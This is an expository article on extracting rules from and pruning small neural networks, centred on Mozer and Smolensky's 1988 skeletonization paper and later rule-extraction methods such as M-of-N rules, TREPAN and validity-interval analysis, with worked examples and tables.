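# Extracting simple rules from neural networks, and accepting lower accuracy for a smaller network

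## The proposal: a few rules that are right on 95 percent of cases

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples and stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Even when the network is right on every case, a person reading those numbers may have no idea how it reaches its answers. Researchers have two main ways of making a network easier to understand. Pruning removes parts of a trained network to leave a smaller one. Rule extraction restates what the network does as a short list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this output". Both usually lower accuracy, the share of cases answered correctly, because the simpler version gets some cases wrong that the original got right.

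The idea of accepting lower accuracy for a smaller network goes back to *Skeletonization*, a 1988 conference paper by Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, followed by a longer article in 1989. They suggested that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right on 95 percent of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. The largest network in the conference paper had only 28 units, and a reader can check the paper's central example by hand.

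### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, and each connection has a number called its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and converts the sum into its own activity. Positive weights push the receiving unit's activity up, and negative weights push it down.

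The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* takes its first example from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that such units can do logic. Suppose two input units, each either on (1) or off (0), connect to an output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit comes on only if its sum exceeds a threshold of 1.5. With both inputs on, the sum is 2 and the output is on. With only one input on, the sum is 1 and the output stays off, so the unit computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, the same unit computes "or". Nothing in the network is labeled "and", so a person has to work out the rule from the two weights and the threshold, which is easy with three numbers but hopeless with thousands.

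The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts units into three classes. Input units receive the case, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Activity in an ordinary layered network runs one way, from the inputs through the hidden units to the output.

The weights of a real network come from training rather than being set by hand. Training starts with random weights and a training set, a collection of inputs paired with the desired outputs. The program puts an input on the input units, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, called the error. In the simplest version, the change to a weight equals a small constant (the learning rate) times the desired output minus the actual output, times the activity of the sending unit. If the output should be 1 but is 0.4, the sending unit's activity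 is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. The program repeats this over the whole training set, often many times. If training goes well, the network also generalizes, meaning it gives good answers on cases outside the training set.

This simple recipe works only for connections that end at an output unit, because only output units have a desired value to compare with. But networks without hidden units are badly limited. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that such networks cannot compute "A or B but not both" with any set of weights. Hidden units remove this limit, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it practical to train them with backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error, and adjusts the weights leading into that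 unit accordingly.

The method's drawback is that the designer doesn't choose what the hidden units respond to, only what each input and output stands for. Training determines what the hidden units respond to, and the weights are the only record of it. Mozer and Smolensky compared networks with brains in this respect, writing that when you open one up, "all you can see is a big pile of goo".

### Three uses for a smaller network

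Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring each unit's relevance, meaning how much the network's error would rise without it, and removing the least relevant units one by one. They called the result a skeleton network and gave three reasons for wanting one.

Two of the reasons for trimming a network concern performance. A network with fewer units has fewer adjustable numbers, so it has less room to memorize the training set and may generalize better. Networks with many hidden units learn fast but tend to generalize less well, so one can start with spare units and trim them later to get some of the speed and some of the generalization. Neither use involves giving up accuracy, so a skeleton network that did worse on the task would be a failure.

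The paper accepts lower accuracy in exchange for simplicity only for the third use, understanding. According to the paper, people who study a network often want to describe what it does with a few "rules" rather than with all its weights, and for that purpose they might choose a simple network that is right on "95% of the cases" over a complex one that is always right. The figure is an illustration with no experiment behind it, and the paper does not argue for 95 percent over 90 or 99.

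They put "rules" in quotation marks because cognitive scientists in 1988 disagreed about whether the mind uses them. On the classical view, the mind works like a digital computer, applying explicit rules to symbols. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, held that knowledge is stored in the weights. The two sides often argued about a network that Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs, regular and irregular, without being given the rule "add -ed". The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that it did poorly on some new regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks cannot master general rules.

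In *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, McMillan and Smolensky (1988) tried to rebuild the past-tense network from eleven parts, one for each class of verb in an existing linguistic classification. They trained a separate set of weights for each class to produce the right past tense for its own verbs and, in the better of two versions, no output for any others. Then they added the eleven sets together. On a score where 1 is a perfect match to the correct verb form, the original network reached 0.95 and the sum of the parts 0.87. They judged 0.87 good enough to yield the correct past tense consistently.

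So the same group was already willing, in the same year, to accept a somewhat worse match in return for a description in rules. But these "soft rules" were long. The network had 460 input and 460 output units, hence 211,600 connections, and each of the eleven rules was a full set of weights of that size. Dividing the network into named pieces had therefore multiplied the amount to read by eleven, whereas skeletonization aimed at pieces that a person could understand. The three researchers, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, later worked together on RuleNet, a network designed to learn explicit condition-action rules. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* describes how they extracted rules from the network at various points in training, put the rules back in, and continued training.

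### One rule and one exception

Only one example in the 1988 paper fits the remark about 95 percent. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each on or off, which makes 16 possible cases. The output should be on whenever A and B are both on, regardless of C and D, and also when all four inputs are off. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on this task, using backpropagation. One hidden unit came to respond to "A and B", which they called the rule, and the other to the all-off case, the exception.

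The table below lists all 16 cases, with 1 for an input that is on and 0 for one that is off. It compares three ways to compute the output without the full network. "Exception alone" turns the output on only when all four inputs are off. "Always off" keeps the output off regardless of the inputs.

| A | B | C | D | Correct output | "A and B" | Exception alone | Always off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
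| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | on | off (wrong) | on | off (wrong) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
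| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | on | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | on | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on | on | off (wrong) | off (wrong) |
| **Cases right** | | | | 16 | 15 (93.75%) | 12 (75%) | 11 (68.75%) |

Mozer and Smolensky credited the rule unit with fifteen cases and the exception unit with one. This slightly overstates the rule's contribution, because the output should be off in eleven of those fifteen cases, and a network that never turned on would also get them right. Compared with that network, the rule adds four correct cases and the exception adds one, so the rule is still clearly the better one to keep.

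In a version of this network with sharp thresholds, the rule unit gives A and B a weight of 1 each, gives C and D a weight of 0, and has a threshold of 1.5. The exception unit gives all four inputs a weight of −1 and has a threshold of −0.5, so any active input switches it off. The output unit computes "or" on the two. The network has ten weights and three thresholds. Deleting the exception unit and its connections leaves five weights and two thresholds, which compute "A and B".

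Mozer and Smolensky described this cut without reporting that they made it. They wrote that the exception unit would be the logical first candidate for removal, and that the remaining network would follow a simple rule and account for 15 of the 16 cases. They trained the network 100 times, and their relevance measure reliably scored the rule unit (1.49 on average) above the exception unit (0.17). It would have been useful to test the cut as well, because activities in their networks ran from −1 to 1. A unit that is off therefore still sends a signal, and deleting it shifts the sum at the output in all 16 cases. Without some adjustment of the output threshold, a few of the other 15 answers might also have become wrong.

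Retraining cannot recover the lost case, because a network with one hidden unit can only compare a single weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. When all inputs are off, the sum is zero and the output must be on, so the threshold must be negative. When only A or only B is on, the output must be off, so neither weight can be higher than the threshold. Because the threshold is negative, two such weights add up to less than the threshold, and the output is off when A and B are both on, when it should be on. This is another form of Minsky and Papert's obstacle. The smaller network must therefore make at least one error, and "A and B" is the only single-threshold function that makes exactly one.

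### The argument in five premises

Mozer and Smolensky gave their reasoning in two sentences and did not spell out what it rests on. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The aim is to understand the network or its task, and not to get the best predictions.
2. A few rules are easier to understand than many weights.
3. The accuracy given up is small.
4. The cases given up matter little for the aim.
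5. The simpler network still tells us something true about the original network or about the task.

The paper explicitly proposes the smaller network only for understanding the original, so nobody has to use the less accurate network in practice. A hospital with an accurate network for reading scans could keep using it for diagnosis and study the smaller one to learn roughly what the original responds to.

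Mozer and Smolensky treated it as obvious that rules are easier to follow than weights. They reported error rates, relevance values and training times, but they did not ask anyone to read a skeleton network, predict what it would do or find a fault in it. Rules do look clearly easier to follow in the example, where a three-word phrase replaces thirteen numbers. But the phrase is that short because this hidden unit happened to learn something that English has words for. A hidden unit with seven middling weights is just as small a piece of network, and it may have no such phrase.

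The size of the loss depends on the comparison. Going from 16 correct cases to 15 lowers accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. "Always off" scores 68.75 percent without any knowledge of the task. The full network gets five more cases right than that and the rule gets four more, so the rule keeps 80 percent of the network's improvement. On a task where one answer is nearly always right, a skeleton could reach 95 percent by always giving that answer, without keeping anything the network learned.

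The number of cases doesn't determine whether the lost case matters. In the table, C and D affect the output only because of the all-off case, which the rule drops, so someone who sees just the rule will conclude that those two inputs do nothing. That is a fair simplification for someone who wants the broad pattern, but a mistake for someone who wants to know which inputs can ever change the output.

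The premise about what we can learn from the simpler network covers two different claims. In their list of uses, Mozer and Smolensky say it helps us understand "the behavior of a network". In their conclusion, they say it gives "a more concise characterization of the underlying regularities of the task". Both claims hold in the rule-plus-exception example, because the surviving unit was part of the original network and also matches most of the truth table. In their other simulations, however, they trained the network again between cuts, which changed the remaining weights. The skeleton may therefore solve the task in a way that the original did not, in which case only the second claim would hold. But they also noticed that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required level even with no further training, so at least some skeletons were already present in the larger network.

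McMillan and Smolensky had a related difficulty with their verb rules. Besides the plain sum, they tried weighting the eleven parts to match the original network's weights as closely as possible. This combination scored 0.52, against 0.87 for the plain sum. They explained that infinitely many sets of weights perform the same task, so networks with similar weights don't necessarily behave alike. By the same reasoning, two networks that behave alike may have little in common inside. A skeleton that gives the right answers is therefore good evidence about the task, but much weaker evidence about how the original network worked.

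The proposal also includes a practical claim, independent of the five premises, that pruning can find the simpler network. A short and nearly correct rule might exist even if pruning misses it, and another method might find it without changing the network. Mozer and Smolensky's evidence for the claim comes mostly from tasks where the smaller network was meant to do the whole job, and in those simulations they retrained the pruned network to the full standard after each cut. This shows that pruning can remove unnecessary parts of a network, but it doesn't show what happens when a cut lowers accuracy, which is the situation the 95 percent remark is about.

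It also leaves open when to stop cutting. Mozer and Smolensky called this the crucial question and, for the time being, fixed the number of cuts in advance. They suggested, but did not test, that a sharp rise in the smallest remaining relevance value might mean the next cut will do serious damage. On the rule-plus-exception network, that signal would probably allow only one cut, since the exception unit has a relevance of 0.17 and the rule unit 1.49. Requiring 95 percent accuracy would allow no cuts, because one error in 16 cases lowers accuracy to 93.75 percent.

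## What counts as a rule, and why a small network can still need many

The case for a skeleton network relies on the assumption that a smaller network needs fewer rules to describe it. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a single rule, and researchers have used several forms of rule.

### Four ways to write a rule

The simplest form is a list of if-then rules with a default. Each rule is a conjunction, meaning that its conditions are joined with "and", and the default covers every case that no rule matches. Mozer and Smolensky's 16-case example needs two rules, one for "A and B" and one for the all-off case, with "off" as the default.

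An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold, as in "if the patient has at least two of fever, cough and sore throat, test for flu". A list of conjunctions needs three rules to cover the same patients, one for each pair of symptoms. An M-of-N rule is an ordinary "and" when M equals N, and an "or" when M equals 1.

A decision tree tests one condition at a time and uses each result to choose the next branch, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Each path from the top to a leaf is a conjunction of the test results along it. A tree for the 16-case example can test A, then B, and test C and D only when A and B are both off, which gives it six leaves.

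The "soft rules" that McMillan and Smolensky found for English verbs differ most from ordinary rules. An ordinary rule has a condition that determines whether it applies, but a soft rule can produce output for any verb. The soft rule for verbs that stay the same in the past tense, such as "beat" and "cut", tended to give other verbs sounds typical of that class. The version trained to produce no output for verbs outside its class comes closer to a rule with a condition, but nobody could read that condition from the weights.

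### One unit and 352,716 rules

Suppose a network has only one unit, which is about as small as a network can be. The unit has 21 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 10.5. It comes on when at least 11 of the inputs are on, so it computes a majority vote.

Some networks turn their output on exactly when at least 11 of their 21 inputs are on. We can write this as a list of conjunctions that turn the output on, with "off" as the default. A rule that covers a case with exactly 11 inputs on must list all 11 as conditions, because a rule that left one out would also apply when only the other ten are on, and then the output should be off. Each of these cases therefore needs its own rule, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11 inputs out of 21. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of these 21", can replace the whole list.

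The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs to the majority unit | Conjunctions needed | Leaves in the smallest decision tree | M-of-N rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 11 | 462 | 924 | 1 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 705,432 | 1 |

The tree needs twice as many leaves as the list has rules because it must also spell out the cases where the output is off. (The tree in the table tests one input at a time. A tree that could test "at least 11 of 21" would need two leaves.)

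How many rules a network needs depends on what form a rule may take. Even a network pruned to a single unit can require hundreds of thousands of plain if-then rules. With the M-of-N form, anyone applying the majority rule by hand still has to check up to 21 inputs and keep count.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, discuss a problem where the choice of rule language also seems to affect learning. It is one of the MONKS problems, a standard set of artificial tests. Each of 432 imaginary figures has six features, and a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six listed conditions hold, such as having a round head or wearing a tie. Expressing this takes 15 rules of six conditions each if the rules are conjunctions, but only one if a rule can require that at least two of the six conditions hold and not at least three. Of 25 learning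 programs other researchers had tried on the problem, only four classified every figure correctly, and the average score was 76.3 percent. Always answering "no" would score 67 percent. On a companion problem that needs only four short conjunctions, the average was 88.8 percent.

Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. Their example is a promoter, a short stretch of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. A protein attaches there if it forms enough chemical bonds across several possible sites, so a rule that counts the bonds fits better than a long list of combinations.

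### Reading rules from the units

There are two main ways to extract rules from a trained network. One is to translate each unit into rules separately, and the other is to infer rules from the network's outputs without examining its internals.

Unit-by-unit extraction usually assumes that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, so each connection passes on either its whole weight or nothing. Translating a unit into rules then means finding which combinations of inputs push its sum over the threshold. Subset search tries single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and records a rule whenever a set of inputs is enough to turn the unit on regardless of the other inputs' values. An input with a negative weight appears in a rule as a condition that the input is off.

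*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) works through an example of a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. The weights from A, C and F are close to 6, and the other four are close to 1. Any two of A, C and F give about 12, which exceeds the threshold, so subset search would return three rules: A and C, A and F, and C and F.

A full search of the subsets is feasible only for units with few connections, because seven inputs have 128 subsets and 30 inputs have more than a billion. Programs that use this method therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano, who applied it to medical diagnosis in 1988, allowed at most four conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik report that this still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

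Towell and Shavlik noticed that these long lists often had an M-of-N rule hidden in them, and designed a method to look for it directly. For the unit with seven inputs, it works like this:

1. Group connections with similar weights. A, C and F form one group, and B, D, E and G form another.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, here 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Drop any group that cannot affect the result. One input from the strong group plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is still below 10.9, while two strong inputs give 12.2 without any help. The weak group never makes a difference, so it goes. Where the arithmetic is less clear, the program switches off each group in turn on the training examples and drops it if no unit's answer changes.
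4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds, because averaging and dropping may have changed when units come on.
5. Write each unit as a rule. This one comes on if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify where possible, here to "at least 2 of A, C and F".

Not every unit simplifies this well. In another of their examples, a unit comes on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules: the unit comes on if two of the first group are true, if one of the first group and two of the second are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. Writing the same thing as plain conjunctions would take 19 rules. If the rewriting takes more than five rules, the program leaves the weighted sum as it is.

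The method is demanding because it needs a network built from rules that people have already written. Towell and Shavlik turned an existing set of rules into a network with one unit for most of the terms in the rules, added weak connections so that it could learn more, and trained it on examples. The hidden units therefore had names before training began, and the extracted rules reuse those names. This works only if the units still respond to the same things after training, which Towell and Shavlik found they usually did in their networks. They say the method doesn't suit networks that start from random weights, which includes the ones Mozer and Smolensky trained.

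Within that limit, the results were good on both real tasks. One was to recognize promoters among 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters. The starting rules came from the biological literature and rejected every sequence, so they were right on half. After training and extraction, the M-of-N rules did about as well on new sequences as the network they came from. The same was true on the other task, which was to find the points where cells cut out superfluous pieces of genetic sequence. The difference between rules and network was not statistically significant in either task, though with only 106 promoter examples a small difference would be hard to detect.

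Subset search did significantly worse than the M-of-N rules on both tasks, even though its lists were far longer. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for the cutting points. When Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network on all the examples, their own method reduced about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One of the nine applies to a region if at least two of three particular letters are in place and none of three unwanted ones is. Five of the nine were still weighted sums, however, and Towell and Shavlik called the whole set "somewhat murky". It may take longer to read than nine plain rules.

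On the cutting points, the extracted rules were slightly more accurate on new cases than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction, which they call "an extreme form of pruning", removing weak connections that had adapted to accidents of the training set. In support, they report that the rules had earlier outperformed the promoter network too, but no longer did once they trained the network in a way that reduced this kind of overfitting.

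The MONKS problems allow a stricter test because the correct rules are known. Towell and Shavlik started networks from deliberately damaged versions of those rules and checked whether training and extraction restored the originals. For the companion problem with four conjunctions, the method recovered the original rules under four of five kinds of damage, and under the fifth it added some useless conditions. For the "exactly two" problem, the method recovered the correct rule whenever the network learned the problem, but under seven of the 15 kinds of damage the network failed to learn even its training examples.

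Jay Alexander and Michael Mozer replaced the grouping step with a direct fit in *Template-Based Procedures for Neural Network Interpretation* (1999). For each possible rule, they worked out a template, the pattern of weights the unit would have if it computed exactly that rule. The program picks the rule whose template is closest to the actual weights. For a simple M-of-N rule, a template gives N inputs the same strength and all others zero. In the unit with weights of 6.1 and 1.1, choosing A, C and F leaves a squared difference of 4.84, from the four weak weights. Choosing all seven inputs leaves about 43, because a single strength has to fit both 6.1 and 1.1. The best N inputs are always the N with the largest weights, so the program doesn't need to try every subset, and the work grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs.

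A close match in weights doesn't guarantee the same answers, however. Suppose the unit had 20 weak inputs with a weight of 0.6 each. Each is negligible alone, but together they add up to 12, enough to turn the unit on without A, C or F. Towell and Shavlik say this cumulative effect of weak connections is the usual reason extracted rules disagree with networks. The only certain way to avoid it is to copy the unit with all its weights, but the copy would be no simpler than the original.

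### Learning a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained network. TREPAN uses the network only to answer queries, which can be about any case, including invented ones. It therefore works regardless of how many units the network has or how they are connected, and it would also work on other kinds of opaque model.

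TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training set with the network's answers, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes. It then starts with a single node that holds all the cases and repeats the following steps.

First it picks the node with the most room for improvement. The score is the share of cases that reach the node, times the share of those on which the tree's prediction still differs from the network's. A node that receives 40 percent of cases and differs from the network on 10 percent of them scores 0.04. It is picked before a node that receives 10 percent of cases and differs on 30 percent of them, which scores 0.03.

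Next, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 cases for choosing that node's test. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, because few training examples reach the nodes there. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating cases that satisfy all the tests above the node and having the network label them. It then looks for the single condition that best separates the network's answers and tries to improve it by adding conditions, which can turn it into an M-of-N test such as "at least 2 of these 3".

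Finally, it checks each new branch. If further queries show with high confidence that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer, the branch ends in a leaf. Otherwise, the branch goes back into the queue. The experiments limited each tree to 15 tests to keep it readable.

Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees from C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data and uses one feature per test. They measured size by the number of tests in the tree and by the number of symbols in those tests, where "2 of these 3" counts as three symbols.

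| Task | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 | Tests: TREPAN | Tests: C4.5 | Symbols: TREPAN | Symbols: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

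The TREPAN trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than C4.5's trees on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees contain fewer tests than C4.5's on every task but more symbols on three. Craven and Shavlik concluded from these counts that the two kinds of tree are about equally comprehensible, but they did not test this on readers.

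They also ran a third program, ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests, as TREPAN does, but learns from the training data without a network. On the protein-coding task, its trees had 66 tests and 455 symbols on average, compared with 10 and 36 for TREPAN, and were slightly less accurate. A richer rule language alone doesn't produce a short description. The extra cases labeled by the network and the cap of 15 tests, which applied only to TREPAN, probably both helped keep its trees small.

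A tree made this way describes the network's answers but not its hidden units. When TREPAN invents cases, it also draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so the cases can combine values that never occur together in practice. The tree may then use some of its few tests to imitate the network in situations that don't arise.

### Proving that a rule holds for every case

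Queries can show that a rule agrees with the network on every case tried so far, but not that it always will. Showing that requires reasoning about many cases at once, and Thrun proposed a way to do this in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995). He noted that methods which turn each unit into a rule work best when connections are sparse and units are either on or off, and that ordinary trained networks may not meet these conditions. His validity-interval analysis instead gives every unit a range of possible activities.

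To test a rule, the analysis assumes that the rule's conditions hold and its conclusion is false. It then works forwards and backwards through the network, narrowing the range of activations possible for each unit. If any range becomes empty, the two assumptions cannot both be true, so the rule holds without exception.

The network with sharp thresholds for Mozer and Smolensky's example is small enough to do this by hand. To check the rule "if A is on and B is off, the output is off", we assume that A is on, B is off and the output is on. The unit for "A and B" receives a sum of exactly 1, below its threshold of 1.5, so it is off. The exception unit receives −1 from A and between −2 and 0 from C and D. Its sum is therefore at most −1, below its threshold of −0.5, so it is off too. With both hidden units off, the output must be off, which contradicts the assumption. These two sums cover all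 four combinations of C and D. With 20 inputs of the same kind in place of C and D, they would cover more than a million combinations.

The method can fail to prove a true rule because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't record how units depend on each other. For example, suppose four hidden units detect "A on", "A off", "B on" and "B off", and an output comes on only when at least three of them are active. Exactly two are always active, so the output never comes on. But each unit can be active in some case, and the ranges don't show that "A on" and "A off" can't be active together, so the analysis finds no contradiction in the output being on. One solution is to analyze the cases A on and A off separately, which gives a proof for each. But every further split doubles the work, and a large network may need many splits.

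Validity-interval analysis also needs a rule to test. Craven and Shavlik point out that Thrun showed how to check an M-of-N rule against a network but gave no search method for finding a small set of such rules.

### Why exact rules are hard to find

Some of these difficulties would remain even with better programming. Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, treated rule extraction as a problem in computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

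A list of statements such as "A or B", "A or not C" and "not B or C" can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each statement. Each hidden unit comes on when its statement is true, and the output comes on only when all the hidden units are on. Deciding whether the output can ever come on therefore means deciding whether some setting of the inputs makes every statement true at once, which is the satisfiability problem. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

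If no setting works, the shortest exact description of the network is just the default, "always off". If some setting works, the description needs at least one rule. A program that always found the shortest exact rules quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. So would a program that could quickly check whether any given rule is exact, because it could check the rule "the output is always off". This is why a fast method like Thrun's must sometimes end without an answer.

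Rules are easier to find for a single unit. Given a case in which the unit is on, one can build the shortest rule that covers it by adding inputs, starting with those that push hardest towards "on", until they guarantee that the unit is on whatever the values of the other inputs. The majority unit is therefore easy to analyze, although its list of rules is too long for a reader to follow. A network with hidden units may have a short exact list that is still impractical to find.

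Accepting a few errors makes a rule much easier to check. Suppose someone draws 59 cases at random and a proposed rule gives the same answer as the network on all of them. If the two disagreed on more than 5 percent of cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 59 draws would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5 percent. Agreement on all 59 is therefore enough to say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rule matches the network on at least 95 percent of cases. This holds however many inputs the network has, whereas checking every case for the promoter network would mean going through about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences.

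This gives the 95 percent remark a justification that Mozer and Smolensky did not offer, since an approximate rule takes little computation to check even where an exact one takes a lot. Sampling makes a rule easy to check, but finding a short and nearly correct one can still be difficult. The guarantee also covers only cases drawn in the same way as the sample, and even there it allows for rare exceptions like the all-off case, which 59 random draws would probably miss in a network with many inputs.

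The hardness result also concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may be much easier to describe. The difficulty of extracting rules from a single unit depends mainly on how many connections lead into it. Reducing these from 30 to 5 cuts the number of subsets to search from about a billion to 32, so pruning a network first can make even an exact search practical.

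## How pruning decides which units and connections to remove

Pruning makes a network easier to describe only if it removes the right parts, and the size of a unit's weights doesn't reliably identify them. Mozer and Smolensky list several reasons a unit with large outgoing weights can still have little effect. Its effects on the next layer may cancel each other out. The units it feeds may already be so strongly on or off that more input hardly changes them, or they may have only weak connections to the layer after that. The unit's own activity may also be nearly constant, in which case a fixed adjustment to the next units' thresholds would have the same effect. They therefore looked for a way to measure how removing a unit changes the network's answers.

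### Estimating relevance without removing the unit

The definition of relevance is a subtraction:

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i

If the total error on the training set is 0.1 with a unit and 0.6 without it, the unit's relevance is 0.5. Measuring this directly means removing each unit in turn and running the whole training set through the remaining network. With 1,000 units and 10,000 training cases, that takes ten million runs, and the program has to repeat the process each time it prunes a unit.

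Mozer and Smolensky avoid this cost by giving each unit a coefficient, alpha, that multiplies the activity it passes on. If o is a unit's activity, w a weight, and f the function that turns a unit's sum into its activity, then

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

An alpha of 1 leaves unit i unchanged, and an alpha of 0 removes it. The unit's relevance is the network's error at alpha = 0 minus its error at alpha = 1.

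Now suppose we turn a unit down only slightly, from 1 to 0.99, and the error rises from 0.100 to 0.105. That is an increase of 0.005 for a change of 0.01, or 0.5 per full unit of alpha. If the error kept rising at the same rate all the way down to alpha = 0, removing the unit would add 0.5. The estimate is therefore the slope of the error at alpha = 1, with its sign reversed because the error normally rises as alpha falls:

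relevance of unit i ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, at αᵢ = 1

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for every unit in one backward pass per training case, much as it calculates the slopes for the weights. The program never has to change alpha, which appears only in the derivation, though some later methods for language models do train such coefficients. Because the slope fluctuates a lot during training, Mozer and Smolensky use a running average, in which each new estimate is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest value.

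They tried the estimate on a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output, trained on ten cases. Input A always agrees with the correct output, so the network needs nothing else. B and C agree with it only partly, and D is unrelated to it. The figures are averages over 100 training runs:

| Input | Correlation with the correct output | Weight to the hidden unit | Estimated relevance |
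|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The relevance estimates correctly show that only input A matters, whereas judging the inputs by their weights would suggest that B matters more than a third as much as A.

The estimate is much less reliable as a measure of size. When Mozer and Smolensky calculated A's relevance from the definition, they got 5.36, more than ten times the estimate. This is probably because the output unit was close to its limit, where weakening an input slightly barely changes the output but removing it changes the output a lot. The error doesn't affect the order of removal, which is all their procedure uses, but it would matter for their suggestion that the program could stop when the lowest relevance value jumps.

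### Why the squared error misranks units

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks in the usual way, by minimizing the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. But they calculated relevance from the linear error, which is the sum of the absolute differences.

In the 16-case example, the choice of error measure determines which hidden unit is removed first. With the linear error, the rule unit scores much higher than the exception unit (1.49 against 0.17). With the squared error, it scores slightly lower (0.029 against 0.033), so pruning would remove the rule unit and keep the exception unit.

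The squared error goes wrong because its slope, which is twice the difference between the output and its target, shrinks as the output approaches the target. Suppose that, late in training, the output is off by 0.02 on each of the 15 ordinary cases and by 0.4 on the all-off case, which the network always learns last. The slopes are then 0.04 and 0.8, so the all-off case counts as much as 20 ordinary cases and outweighs all 15 together. The slope of the linear error has magnitude 1 in both cases.

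This method cannot rank the units of a fully trained network. Turning a unit down has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by the same proportion. Once training has reached a minimum of the squared error, a tiny change to the weights no longer changes the error, so the slope is zero for every unit, however important it is. Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev (2003) describe the same problem for slope-based pruning methods in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*. They solve it by shifting the network's weights slightly at random, several times, and averaging the slopes measured after each shift.

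The trouble comes from using a slope to predict the effect of removing a unit completely. The squared error would work well enough if the program actually removed the units. In the version of the example with sharp thresholds, removing the rule unit produces four wrong answers and removing the exception unit produces one, so the rule unit ranks higher under both kinds of error.

### What skeletonization achieved

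The program trains the network until every output is within a set margin of its target, estimates the relevance of each unit, removes the unit with the lowest estimate, and repeats these steps. Mozer and Smolensky tested this procedure on three more problems, pruning the inputs in one and the hidden units in the other two.

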